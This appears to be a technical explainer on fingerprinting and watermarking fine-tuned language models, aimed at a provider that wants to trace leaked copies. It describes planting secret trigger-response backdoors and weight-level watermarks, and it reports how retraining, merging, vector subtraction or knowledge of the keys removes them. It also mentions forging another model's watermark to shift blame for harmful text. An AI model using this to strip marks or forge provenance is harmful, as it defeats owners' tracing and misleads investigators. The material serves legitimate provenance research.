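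This does less harm because the model has less to change. Raising "lemon" from 3% to 90% multiplies its odds by about 290, while raising "trombone" from one in a million to 90% multiplies its odds by 9 million. The model also learns nothing false, because lemon tarts are something grandmothers bake.

Skipping the top 80% rules out ordinary responses such as "cake", which almost any model would give. Because the response is then drawn at random, someone who knew the method and the key, and had the unmarked model, could work out the three candidates but would still guess the right one only a third of the time.

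The drawback is that each match is weaker evidence. An unmarked model that samples at random will output "lemon" three times in a hundred, but it would almost never output "eleven brass buttons" in response to a question about a heron. A provider therefore has to try many keys and count the matches. If every response has a 3% chance, an unmarked model will match at least five keys out of ten about five times in a million. This is one reason Nasery and colleagues put so much emphasis on fitting many fingerprints into one model. Another is that a key is no longer secret once the provider has tried it on a host, so each check needs new keys.

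### Two safeguards and what they cost

Training a model on thousands of secret questions and answers can damage it, even when the answers are plausible. Nasery and colleagues use two safeguards to limit this damage.

One is to average the marked weights with the original ones:

θ_new = (1 − λ) · θ_marked + λ · θ_original

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to move the weights back toward their values before fingerprinting. If training moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.540 and λ is 0.25, the weight ends at 0.530. Averaging shrinks every change that fingerprinting made, whether useful or accidental. The fingerprints can survive this because the model still outputs "lemon" as long as "lemon" remains more likely than "cake", even if its probability falls below 99%.

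The other safeguard is to mix ordinary text into the training data. If training on the fingerprints starts to make "lemon" more likely in every sentence about baking, the loss on the ordinary sentences rises, and training then lowers the probability of "lemon" again. The ordinary instructions in Instructional Fingerprinting served the same purpose.

With this method, Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, without a significant loss of ability. Earlier schemes managed about a hundredth as many. A provider that used 20 new keys for each check could run more than 1,200 checks on one copy before repeating a key.

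They also tested the same model with 1,024 fingerprints, with and without the safeguards. Without them, the model averaged 58.0 on standard benchmarks, and 97.1% of the fingerprints still worked after it had trained on other data. With them, the average rose to 61.1, but the share of fingerprints that still worked fell to 77%. Both safeguards keep the model close to its original state, so it learns the fingerprints less deeply and later training removes more of them.

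Most providers should accept that trade-off, because the customer benefits from the extra 3.1 points on every query, while persistence matters only if the copy ends up where it shouldn't. If 77% of the 1,024 fingerprints persist, nearly 800 still work. A provider that tests 20 of its keys can expect about 15 correct responses from the marked copy and fewer than one from an unmarked model, which has a 3% chance of answering each key correctly. A provider that wants a wider margin can add more keys, since the model evidently has room for them.

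Persistence matters more when the provider expects heavy retraining, which could push the 77% much lower, or when a host allows only a few queries. To improve persistence, Nasery and colleagues also tried a version based on meta-learning, which simulates the kind of training a customer might do later and adjusts the fingerprints to withstand it. It kept 99.3% of the fingerprints, with a benchmark score of 58.7. Both results are better than those from training without safeguards, but the model still loses most of the ability that the safeguards would have preserved.

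### Checking the marked copy

The provider should first check that the keys work under the settings a host might use. Jiashu Xu's team tried their keys ten times on each of the 12 descendants, using random sampling. The average success rate ranged from 87.5% to 100%, so a provider shouldn't discard a key because it failed once.

It is harder to tell whether the fingerprints have made the copy worse. Fine-tuning changes a model's scores anyway, so the fair comparison is with a copy trained on the same customer's data without the fingerprints. The test also needs many questions. With 500, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a provider could easily miss a 3-point loss. General benchmarks may miss damage to the customer's own task, so a provider can also test the copy on customer examples held back from training. If the scores drop, the provider should avoid keys close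 to the customer's subject.

A marked model can also give its secret response without being asked the secret question. Instructional Fingerprinting tested four marked models by having each write 2,000 texts with no prompt, and the hedgehog response appeared once in the 8,000 texts. Accidental triggers are more common. Cai and colleagues found that 83% of random strings set off the fingerprint in one model that they had marked with the older method. A customer who typed gibberish into that model would probably discover the mark, and the provider would have trouble using it as evidence.

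### Newer designs from 2026

*The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed question-and-answer pairs with a mark on how a model builds its concluding sentences on one subject, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis. In this method, called PROSE, the owner picks a few secret sentence structures, for example a particular way of relating clinical evidence to a diagnosis. These structures describe how the ideas in a sentence connect, so the wording can vary.

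Another language model then writes answers whose conclusions follow the structures. Software discards answers that don't match closely enough, and the owner trains the model on the rest, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary data. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new questions on the subject and counts the conclusions that fit. Based on unmarked models, Sun and colleagues allow for up to about 3% of answers matching by chance. They require more than 22 matches so that an unmarked model would be wrongly identified in at most 1 in 1,000 checks.

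PROSE passed all 57 tests on three marked models, including tests after compression and further training, and no unmarked model was mistaken for a marked one. The mark also carried over to another model trained on the marked model's answers, even when only 5% of those answers were about the chosen subject. In this respect PROSE is more like a watermark than an ordinary fingerprint, because its signal is present in normal output.

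A fine-tuning service would have trouble using this method to tell customers apart, because there are only so many natural ways to end a diagnosis. Sun and colleagues tested whether one developer could show ownership, not whether thousands of differently marked copies could be told apart. The mark also affects every answer on its subject, and a hospital might not want the provider's record-keeping to shape its model's conclusions, even if they read fluently.

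Sun and colleagues also tested Perinucleus fingerprints. They trained 1,024 of them into each of three models through LoRA and could still identify all three at every sampling temperature they tried. In *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), LoRA taught a model only 49.2% of that paper's fingerprints. The two results are compatible because the second paper's keys mix several languages in a sentence, and its 49.2% counts individual pairs, while Sun and colleagues counted whole models identified. LoRA may miss some pairs and still leave enough to recognise the copy. *The Shape of Ownership* therefore gives adapter-based services some reason for confidence, but they should count how many keys each copy has learned.

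*Construction-Driven Injection* replaces the training run with model editing, which calculates a small change to selected weights that ties a particular question to a particular answer. This method planted 99.5% of the mixed-language fingerprints in Qwen3.5-9B, a recent open model, and most survived further training. Liu and colleagues list other designs of this kind, including EditMark, which uses more natural questions. Direct editing gives the provider closer control over what changes, but mixed-language questions would look odd to a host whose users all write in English.

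A service with thousands of customers may care more about how long each mark takes to add. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), a separate network generates the fingerprint's weights from a written description, so the provider doesn't have to train every copy. Nearly all of the marked models with 3 billion or 7 billion weights kept their fingerprints after further training. The test used ten marked versions of each model and included only those whose fingerprint worked at first, so a provider would still have to check each copy before delivery.

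*ForgetMark* uses naturally worded questions as keys but plants no secret response, so a host has no odd phrase to block. The owner trains the model to unlearn its usual answers to these questions, then checks whether the probabilities of those answers have changed. But when a host returns only text, as many do, the owner has to infer the change from the model's answers, which takes more queries and gives weaker evidence.

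## Where in the fine-tuning job to insert the mark

Once a provider has chosen its secret pairs, it must decide when to train the model on them. It can mark the base model before any customer's job begins, mark each copy after its job ends, or train each copy on the pairs and the customer's data together. These options differ in cost and risk, and the way the provider delivers the copy can rule one of them out.

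### An exported adapter leaves the base model behind

Suppose a provider marks an open base model, which changes one of its weight matrices from W to W + M. It then trains a customer's adapter on top. While the provider hosts the result, the model uses

W + M + (α / r) · BA

and gives the secret answer to the heron question. The customer then downloads the adapter, which contains only B and A, and loads it onto the public version of the base, which is still W. M stays on the provider's machines. The customer has lost the mark without attacking it or even knowing about it. The copy may also work slightly worse than it did in the provider's tests, because the adapter learned to correct a model that included M.

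One version of the method in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* puts part of the mark in the embedding table, which LoRA training normally doesn't change. As a result, the customer's training can't erase that part, but the exported adapter doesn't contain it.

An adapter for a public base must carry its mark in B and A. A customer who receives full weights also gets M, and if the base is private, the customer has no unmarked version of the base to swap in.

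### Marking the base model first

Marking the base model once covers every customer, so each additional customer adds almost no work. However, every copy then has the same mark, which can show that a leaked model came from the provider but not who leaked it. To tell customers apart, the provider would need a separately marked base for each. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, that means storing 16 GB per customer, and the provider could no longer run many small adapters on one shared base.

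Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprint Vector*, list three other drawbacks. A mark added to the base doesn't reach copies the provider has already made from it. The customer's own training may wear the mark away before delivery. Marking may also make the base harder to fine-tune, although they support this point with hypothetical examples, not measurements.

Researchers disagree about how much a customer's training weakens a fingerprint. In *KinGuard* (2026), two passes of LoRA training on ordinary instruction data completely erased fingerprints made with Chain & Hash. Russinovich, Cai and Salem, who invented the method, trained a marked model for three passes on medical conversations and could still verify it within 25 attempts (*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, 2026). Their test requires only two correct answers out of ten and allows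 repeated tries, whereas *KinGuard* reports the share of keys that work, so a weak fingerprint could pass their test and fail the one in *KinGuard*. A provider that marks a model before the customer's job should check the mark again afterwards.

### Marking the finished copy

If the provider marks a copy after the customer's training, only training after delivery can weaken or erase the mark. The provider can also compare the marked copy with the unmarked model, and discard the copy and try again if it performs worse. The main risk is that marking damages the model and, because it comes last, no later training on the customer's data repairs the damage.

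Russinovich and colleagues tested this order by training adapters on medical conversations and then adding fingerprints to the finished adapters. They report the number of attempts needed for two models, with random and natural keys, under seven instructions that a host might give the model, such as to answer like a pirate. One attempt was enough in 27 of the 28 combinations, and the other took two. The adapters' loss on held-out data rose by less than 2%. These tests did not include further training of the marked adapters.

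The drawback is that every customer needs a separate marking run, and how long each run will take is hard to predict. Russinovich and colleagues used eight high-end graphics chips. They marked the full Llama-3-8B base model in about eight minutes, but the instruction-tuned version took between 66 minutes and more than ten hours, because their software keeps training until every fingerprint reaches 90% probability. Three runs with the same settings took 71, 523 and 611 minutes. Marking an adapter should take less computation, but they give no times for it.

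### Reusing one mark as a Fingerprint Vector

The Fingerprint Vector method avoids separate marking runs. The provider trains the mark into the base model once and subtracts the original weights:

τ = θ_marked − θ_base

The difference, τ, is the vector. The provider then adds it to any copy that descends from the same base:

θ_delivered = θ_copy + λ · τ

where λ sets the strength and is normally 1. If marking moved a weight from 0.500 to 0.503, τ is 0.003 for that weight. If a customer's training moved the same weight to 0.512, the delivered copy has 0.515. The provider can do this addition in moments and needs none of the customer's data. The method relies on the two sets of changes not interfering much with each other.

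A fingerprint usually still works after being added to a model that has already been fine-tuned. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 on trigger-response pairs from Instructional Fingerprinting, and 87.5% of the pairs worked. They then added the resulting weight changes to eight models descended from Llama 2. The share of pairs that worked was again 87.5% in six of these models, 100% in one and 62.5% in the other. Pairs made from under-trained tokens worked every time. In five other model families, both kinds of pair worked every time after the transfer.

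Later training affected the two kinds of fingerprint very differently. Two passes of LoRA training erased every under-trained-token pair, whether the researchers had trained it in directly or added it as a vector. A copy of Mistral-Instruct marked with the vector kept 87.5% to 100% of its Instructional Fingerprinting pairs. WizardMath, a mathematics model based on Llama 2, kept 37.5% to 87.5% of these pairs when marked with the vector, and all of them when the researchers had trained them in directly.

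Adding a vector seriously damaged Mistral-Instruct, as did marking it directly. Xu and colleagues describe the transfer as harmless because copies with an added vector score about as well as copies marked directly. Mistral-Instruct averaged 59.3% on ten benchmarks when unmarked and 42.6% with the Instructional Fingerprinting vector. On three of those tests, each with three possible answers, the copy with the vector scored between 33% and 34%, no better than guessing. WizardMath's average rose slightly, from 49.9% to 51.1%. Perinucleus pairs and the safeguards described earlier might produce a less damaging vector, but the experiments did not include them.

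A shared vector identifies the provider but not the customer, and anyone who obtained τ could subtract it from any copy. A provider could train a different vector for each customer, even before the customer's data arrives, but it would again need one marking run per customer.

### Fitting the mark inside an adapter

The vectors in these experiments come from training all of the model's weights, so each is as large as the model and won't fit exactly into a small adapter. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*, solve this by training the mark as a LoRA adapter in the first place. They merged it into full models, but the same arithmetic works for an exported adapter. If the customer's adapter is BA with rank 16 and the mark is B_m A_m with rank 8, then, with the scaling factors folded in,

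BA + B_m A_m = [B  B_m] · [A ; A_m]

where the square brackets place B_m beside B and A_m beneath A. The result is one adapter of rank 24. The provider would have to mix its columns before delivery, or the last eight would contain the mark and nothing else.

The fingerprints worked perfectly in all eight models that received a marking adapter. Training an adapter takes minutes and less than 24 GB of memory, compared with about an hour and 64 GB for training every weight. Later training weakened these fingerprints by different amounts. In WizardMath, 90% of the Instructional Fingerprinting pairs survived training on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of written instructions and answers, and 50% survived training on 10,000. None survived training on ShareGPT, a collection of long chatbot conversations.

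Even fingerprints trained into all of WizardMath's weights disappeared after the ShareGPT training. But in the Fingerprint Vector paper, which has the same lead author and used much the same test, all fingerprints of that kind survived. Small details of the setup evidently matter a lot, so a provider should run its own tests before relying on either result.

Combining adapters can also weaken a mark. Users often add several to one base model, and they may subtract one, for example to make the model forget a skill. *LoRAGuard* (Lv, Xiahou and colleagues, 2025) found that adding five other adapters weakened an ordinary backdoor mark and that subtracting the marked adapter almost erased it.

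Their solution uses two marks, one that appears when a user adds the adapter and one that appears when a user subtracts it. They train both marks with a changing selection of unrelated adapters attached, so that the marks still work when combined with other adapters. The provider can then merge the marks into an adapter it has already trained for a customer, or train them alongside the customer's task.

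In a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, both marks worked every time with three other adapters attached. With nine attached, the model's accuracy fell to 59%, so the marked adapter had lost most of its usefulness, but the two marks still worked 100% and 68% of the time. However, the secret response was either "positive" or "negative", which an unmarked model will often give anyway, so the test gives little evidence of whether the marks could tell thousands of customers apart.

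### Training the mark with the customer's data

The simplest way to train the mark and the customer's task together is to add the secret pairs to the customer's examples. A few dozen extra examples add almost nothing to the cost of a job with thousands. But if the finished copy does poorly, the provider can't tell whether the pairs or the customer's data caused the problem unless it trains a second copy without the pairs.

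Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, use a secret matrix instead of secret questions. They place a fixed matrix C between the two trainable ones, so that the model learns the customer's task using W + BCA. Before delivery they split C into two factors, C₁ and C₂, and fold one into each neighbour:

B′ = BC₁ and A′ = C₂A

The customer receives an ordinary-looking adapter. To check a leaked adapter with white-box access, the owner recovers C using private copies of B and A.

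After one more pass of training on the same or different data, Oh and colleagues could still detect C in all four of their tests. The weakest result had about a nine in a million probability of arising by chance. Their method increased training time on Llama-2-7B from 12.0 to 19.6 hours, and the model's average score on commonsense questions rose from 81.7% to 83.8%. But the average score on a set of image-and-text tasks fell from 66.9% to 63.1%, which is hard to reconcile with their claim of no loss in performance.

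A provider that archives its adapters can already match a leaked file without SEAL. SEAL adds evidence that the owner can show to an outsider. During training, the owner alternates between C and a second secret matrix that it never releases, and can later show that the adapter works with either one. Someone who has only the leaked file would struggle to produce a second matrix that works.

Changing the mark in SEAL requires a new training job. For image generators, *AuthenLoRA* (2025) trains the mark and the artistic style together but adds a small network that can change the hidden message afterwards. A provider could use this to give several customers the same style with different marks. However, the adapters are larger than usual, and the mark can leave visible traces in the images.

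### Generating the mark from a description

*Prompt2Fingerprint*, from May 2026, replaces the marking run with a single calculation. Its generator network takes a description such as "if you receive this string, answer with customer 0412" and outputs a LoRA adapter that should produce that behaviour.

Training the generator takes 25 to 120 hours on one GPU, and the provider must do it once for each base model. The training software attaches each generated adapter to the language model, measures how well the model gives the described response, and adjusts the generator to reduce the error, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged.

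The researchers trained generators for 15 models on 1,988 descriptions and tested them on 300 new ones. Between 96% and 100% of the fingerprints worked. After they quantised the marked models to 8 bits, about 94% to 100% worked. After three more passes of training on other data, 146 of 150 marked models kept their fingerprints.

The test for whether a fingerprint "worked" was lenient. The researchers sampled 100 answers with the key and 100 without it, scored each for similarity to the planned response, and counted a success if the two groups differed significantly at the 5% level, even if the model never gave the exact response. Passing this test shows that the fingerprint has some effect, but not that a service can use it to tell one customer from another, as it needs to.

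After marking, 14 of the 15 models did worse on OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, by up to 5.5 points. Average scores still rose for 13 of the 15, but mainly because of large gains on one reading test. The researchers think those gains may come from the ordinary instructions in the training data. They marked only general-purpose models, so nobody yet knows how well a generated mark works when a provider adds it to a model already fine-tuned for a customer's task.

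### A provider with 2,048 customers

The table covers a hypothetical provider that trains adapters for an open model with 8 billion weights and exports one to each of 2,048 customers. Each training job takes two hours on one graphics chip, and marking a finished adapter takes ten minutes. The table applies SEAL's 63% increase in training time to these jobs and uses the published range for Prompt2Fingerprint.

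| Approach | Extra chip-hours for all customers | Does the mark identify the customer? | Is it in the exported adapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the base once | About 1 | No | No |
| Add one shared marking adapter to every copy | Under 1 | No | Yes |
| Run a separate marking job on each finished adapter | 341 | Yes | Yes |
| Mix secret pairs into each customer's data | Almost none, or 4,096 with an unmarked copy of each for comparison | Yes | Yes |
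| Use SEAL | About 2,600 | Yes, with the leaked weights | Yes |
| Use Prompt2Fingerprint | 25 to 120 | Only if responses are exact enough | Yes, but untested on customised copies |

At $2 per chip-hour, separate marking runs would cost $682, or about 33 cents per customer. Prompt2Fingerprint would save at most $632 across the whole business, which hardly justifies relying on a less proven method. If each run instead took 75 minutes on eight chips, about the average for Russinovich and colleagues when they marked the instruction-tuned Llama with natural keys, the total would be about $41,000. A generator would then be worth a serious trial, although even at a 98% success rate, about 41 of the 2,048 copies would have no working mark.

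The provider might also combine a few reusable marks into a code. Eleven marking adapters, each either present or absent, give 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, one for every customer. But if later training erased one mark, the code would point to a different customer. Using two marking adapters for each position, one for 0 and one for 1, would be safer because a lost mark would make a digit unknown rather than wrong. Every copy would then contain 11 marks. Xu and colleagues tested only two at once, and the damage from 11 could be considerable.

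The provider's best choice is to run a separate marking step on each finished adapter. It should keep the unmarked adapter until the marked one passes a test on the customer's held-out examples. If it later delivers a private model with full weights, it could also put a shared mark in the base model. If retraining removed the customer's own mark, the shared mark might still identify the model as the provider's, although the same retraining could erase both.

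## Statistical watermarks and traits the base model already has

Unlike a fingerprint, a watermark is present in ordinary answers, so the provider can look for it in whatever the suspect model writes. However, it slightly distorts every answer, or at least every answer on one subject. Intrinsic fingerprints, which are traits the base model already has, don't distort answers, but they identify only the base model.

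### The green-list test

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known watermark. It acts each time the model is about to write a token:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list holds a fixed share of the tokens, γ.
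3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely before, a green one comes up 88% of the time. But a red token that had a 99% probability, such as "Obama" after "Barack", still comes up at least 93% of the time. The bias therefore mainly affects the output where a sentence could continue in several good ways.

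Anyone with the secret key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without running the model. If a text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

An unmarked text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5 should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If a text contains 125, z is 25 / 7.07, or about 3.5. Under the normal approximation, the chance of at least 125 green tokens in unmarked text is about one in 5,000. The exact binomial chance is one in 4,000, so the approximation slightly overstates the evidence for a watermark. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) also reports more false positives than the z-test predicts for texts of this length.

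A false-positive rate of one in 4,000 is too high for a service. If 2,048 customers each have their own secret key, checking one unwatermarked text against all the keys will produce at least one false match about 40% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a stricter cutoff of z = 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens out of 200 and has a false-positive rate of about one in 30,000. Their watermarked model averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test detected 98.4% of its texts.

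Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised. Many customised models do narrow jobs, and a copy that only sorts complaints into categories writes too little, and too predictably, to carry a watermark. Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an unwatermarked article that repeats his name could be flagged as watermarked, so the owner should count each repeated phrase only once.

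### Moving the bias into the weights

All four steps run in the provider's serving software, which is not exported with the model. The customer's own software picks tokens without adding δ, so the exported model's output has no watermark.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, showed that a model can learn the bias itself. They freeze the original model as a teacher, apply the green-list step to its probabilities, and train a second copy to match the result. The loss is

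L(θ) = Σₜ KL( W(p₀(· | x₍<t₎)) ‖ p_θ(· | x₍<t₎) )

where p₀ gives the original model's probabilities for the next token, W applies the green-list step, p_θ gives the probabilities of the model in training, and KL measures the gap between two sets of probabilities. In a simpler version, the watermarked teacher writes 640,000 passages and the second model trains on them as ordinary examples.

Both versions worked on Llama 2 7B. With the stronger watermarks, a typical 200-token text scored so high that unmarked text would match it less than once in 10,000 times. Weaker watermarks were harder to learn. Each version used about 164 million tokens of training text, far more than a customer would supply in a job with a few thousand examples. Further training on ordinary text also removed the bias.

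Other people's models can also learn a watermark from a provider's output, which helps the provider catch people who train on it. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025) trained models on watermarked answers. The answers had a z-score for the watermark of about 20, and text from the trained models still had a z-score of about 6.

A watermark can also be ambiguous evidence, because a model can learn it from another model's output. Gu and colleagues trained a model to imitate another model's watermark, so that its harmful text would appear to come from the other model. They conclude that nobody should use a watermark to blame a particular model. If a provider finds one customer's watermark in a suspect's answers, the suspect may be running that customer's copy, or may have trained a different model on answers from the customer's public chatbot.

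### How four watermarks compare

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) avoids the long training run by changing only the model's last matrix, which turns its internal state into a score for each token. It adds an offset to this matrix so that the internal state determines which of a fixed number of prepared green lists to favour. Texts with similar meanings lead to similar lists, which helps the watermark survive rewording.

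The team compared OpenStamp with three other watermarks on Llama 2 7B: Gu and colleagues' trained-in version; GaussMark, which adds random noise to selected weights; and Unremovable, which favours the same tokens in every context. They measured text quality by perplexity, which is lower when another model assigns the text a higher probability. At a perplexity of about 13.3 and a 1% false-positive rate, OpenStamp caught at least 99.9% of marked texts, Unremovable about 87%, and the other two 45% to 55%.

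The next table shows the share of watermarked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate, before and after training on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Each method uses the settings the team chose for it.

| Watermark | News text, before training | News text, after training | Answers to instructions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | 99.8% | 100% | 69.9% |
| Unremovable | 99.4% | 96.5% | 70.7% |
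| GaussMark | 84.6% | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Trained-in green list | 98.6% | 95.2% | 9.0% |

The last column matters most to a fine-tuning service, because customers mostly use their copies to follow instructions. A provider that tested only news text would wrongly conclude that its watermark had survived. Rounding the weights to 4 bits, by contrast, hardly affected any of the four.

OpenStamp suits private models delivered with full weights. The provider could give each customer a different secret seed, which changes the green lists without a new training run, although Bakshi and colleagues tested marks for only a single owner. OpenStamp doesn't suit public base models, because anyone could restore the original last matrix. Its test compares how likely the text is under the marked and original models. The typical result for text the marked model didn't write depends on who or what wrote it, so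 a provider can't give one false-positive rate for all text, although it can with the green-list count.

More training weakens a watermark further. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested a newer watermark on Llama 3 8B. After 300 steps of training on mathematics problems, the test caught 43% of marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and after 1,500 steps it caught 17%. For the best earlier method, the figures were 22% and 8%. When the watermarked model was merged in equal parts with the original, the test caught 28%. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) addresses merging by simulating it while the model learns the watermark. These gains haven't overturned the conclusion of *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), which tested the methods then available and found none truly durable.

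### Domain-Specific Watermarks

A provider can make up for a weak watermark by collecting more text. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. Its method, first called Domain-Specific Watermarks, confines the watermark's bias to one subject or language so that the rest of the model's output stays unchanged. In the main tests, the model watermarks its answers to questions in French.

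Training minimises two losses together:

L = L_mark(French text) + λ · L_keep(other text)

L_mark is the imitation loss from the previous method. L_keep adds up every increase in a token's probability compared with the original model, so it is zero only when the two models behave identically on the other text. The constant λ sets how strongly training preserves the original model's behaviour on that text.

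To check a suspect model, the provider asks it 1,000 questions in French, joins the answers and runs one green-list test on the combined text. At up to 200 tokens per answer, this costs about $0.20 at GPT-5's prices. When γ = 0.5, a text of 200,000 tokens needs to be only 50.5% green to reach z = 4. Later training can therefore remove most of the bias from each answer and still leave enough to detect in the combined text.

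Gloaguen and colleagues marked three models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights and checked each one five times in every condition. They found the mark every time, including after quantisation, after deletion of half the weights, and after training on three public datasets. It even survived training on French conversations. Unmarked versions never triggered a match.

The marked models' average benchmark scores fell by at most one point. Scores on the French test fell by one to three points. The smallest model lost six points on a coding test, which the team attributes to small models' sensitivity to any fine-tuning.

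In the same experiments, a set of 1,024 natural-question fingerprints failed in 17 of 18 fine-tuning runs. The fingerprint's inventors had measured 77% persistence with their safeguards on, easily enough to pass in these experiments. The two teams used different models and training, and a provider can't tell from the published results which outcome to expect for its own copies.

The method could also make it easier to search for a customer. If each customer's copy used its own secret key, the provider could test the same 1,000 answers against every key without sending another query. For 10,000 customers and a 1% overall chance of a false match, the cutoff would rise only from z = 4 to about 4.75. However, each copy would need its own training run, and the published tests cover one owner's key at a time.

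Choosing the subject to mark is harder for a customised copy than for a general chatbot. A host can avoid the check by refusing questions on the marked subject. This would make a general assistant less useful, but an English-language legal chatbot loses nothing if the marked subject is French. A subject the host has to answer is safer for the provider, but then the watermark distorts the customer's own work. A host with the weights can also learn to suppress the bias, as Nasery and colleagues showed.

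### WAPITI: adding a watermark to a finished copy

Training a watermark into a customised model can ruin the model. In *WAPITI*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tried to watermark a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics. They added the watermark after the mathematics training, before it, or through the training examples. In all three cases, the model's score on school-level word problems fell nearly to zero, and its text showed almost no watermark. The mathematics dataset could supply only about 2% of the watermarked examples the model needed.

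Their solution resembles the Fingerprint Vector. They train the watermark into the base model once and add the resulting weight changes to each customised copy. This works when the watermark and the customer's training change the weights in unrelated directions. Chen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of less than 1% between the two sets of changes, where 100% would mean the same direction.

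The mathematics copy and a copy trained to answer questions both kept nearly all their ability. Chen and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random marked text scores higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With green-list watermarks, three customised versions of Llama 2 had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.92. A chat model from the smaller Pythia family reached only 0.61, so a provider would have to test how well the watermark transfers for each base model it offers.

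Further training on web text greatly weakened the watermark within 400 steps, but it also made the copy worse at mathematics. Chen and colleagues count this as a defence, because a thief who removes the watermark also loses the skill they wanted to steal. This defence is weaker against a dishonest customer, who still has the original training examples and could mix them with the web text to preserve the skill.

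Like a Fingerprint Vector, a shared watermark vector doesn't identify the customer and won't fit into an exported adapter. A separate vector for each customer would need its own long training run. Bakshi and colleagues mention a method that trains a watermark directly into LoRA adapters, but describe it as expensive and hard to tune.

### Comparing weights and activations

An intrinsic fingerprint needs no preparation, so a provider can use one for copies it has already delivered. In their survey, Liu and colleagues sort these methods by whether they compare models' weights, internal activity or answers.

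Comparing two models' weights number by number fails if someone has shuffled one model's internal units, which can be done without changing its answers. HuRef calculates quantities that stay the same after such a shuffle. REEF gives both models the same texts and compares their activations, the numbers that pass between layers. It measures whether texts whose activations are close together or far apart in one model are also close together or far apart in the other.

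Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use a trait that comes from safety training. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, and their activations shift in a consistent direction when they read one. For each layer ℓ, Xu and Sheng calculate

r_ℓ = (h_ℓ − s_ℓ) / ‖h_ℓ − s_ℓ‖

where h_ℓ is the average activation on harmful requests and s_ℓ the average on harmless ones. They average these directions over the middle layers and compare two models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones.

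| Change to the base model | Similarity to the base |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Merging with another model | 0.67 to 0.79 |

Independently trained models had similarity scores below 0.1. Xu and Sheng tested 76 derived models from six families and matched every one to the right family. Removing a model's safety training lowered its similarity to about 0.5, still far above the scores of unrelated models. A heavily pruned model scored only about 0.3 against other descendants of its base. That is uncomfortably close to Xu and Sheng's suggested cutoff of 0.2, especially as they checked it on only eight unrelated models.

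On a set of 48 derived models, the three intrinsic methods, HuRef, REEF and the refusal direction, each identified the correct base every time. The secret answers used by Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash appeared only 52% and 58% of the time. The comparison slightly favours the intrinsic methods, since they only had to choose among six known families, but it still shows how much having the weights helps.

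### Probing a model through its answers

When the suspect model is a chatbot, the provider has to find inherited traits in its answers. LLMmap sends a few hand-written questions and matches the style of the answers to known models. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which searches for questions that the base model answers in a distinctive way.

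Each LLMPrint question asks for a random word and ends with a string of 20 tokens. A search program adjusts the string until the base model slightly favours one word from a chosen pair, perhaps "tiger" over "wolf". The search minimises

L = −log σ(z⁺ − z⁻) + α|z⁺ − z⁻| + β · R

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the model's scores for the two words and σ squeezes their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the intended preference and the second keeps it narrow, because an unrelated model is unlikely to share a narrow preference. R is a penalty for letting other words crowd out the pair, which would make the result unstable after fine-tuning.

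Hu and colleagues build 300 of these questions for a base model, which takes about 60 hours on one GPU. They count how many of the base model's 300 preferences a suspect model shares. They set the cutoff at 1.64 standard deviations above the average agreement of 13 unrelated models. One query per question is enough if the host reveals token probabilities. If the host returns only text, the provider asks each question 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries, which the host could easily notice.

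In tests of five base models against nearly 700 derived ones, LLMPrint used text alone to recognise 87% to 96% of fine-tuned descendants and 81% to 98% of quantised ones, with false positives of 1.5% or less. For Llama 3 8B, LLMmap recognised 79% of fine-tuned descendants and wrongly matched 8% of unrelated models. It was useless on quantised models, where it recognised 33% of descendants and wrongly matched 56% of unrelated models. LLMPrint also recognised 64 of 70 merged models. The models it missed tended to be badly degraded copies; the missed Mistral descendants had lost about 20 points on a general knowledge test.

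Asking each question more times can increase false positives. When Hu and colleagues asked each question 200 times instead of 100, the false positive rate for Llama 3 8B rose to 9.3%.

They also tested hosts who knew about the method and retrained their copies to escape it. All the copies had been recognisable beforehand.

| What the host knew | Copies still recognised |
|---|---|
| The general idea of the method | 96.7% |
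| The method, its settings and the opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| The exact questions and word pairs | 0% |

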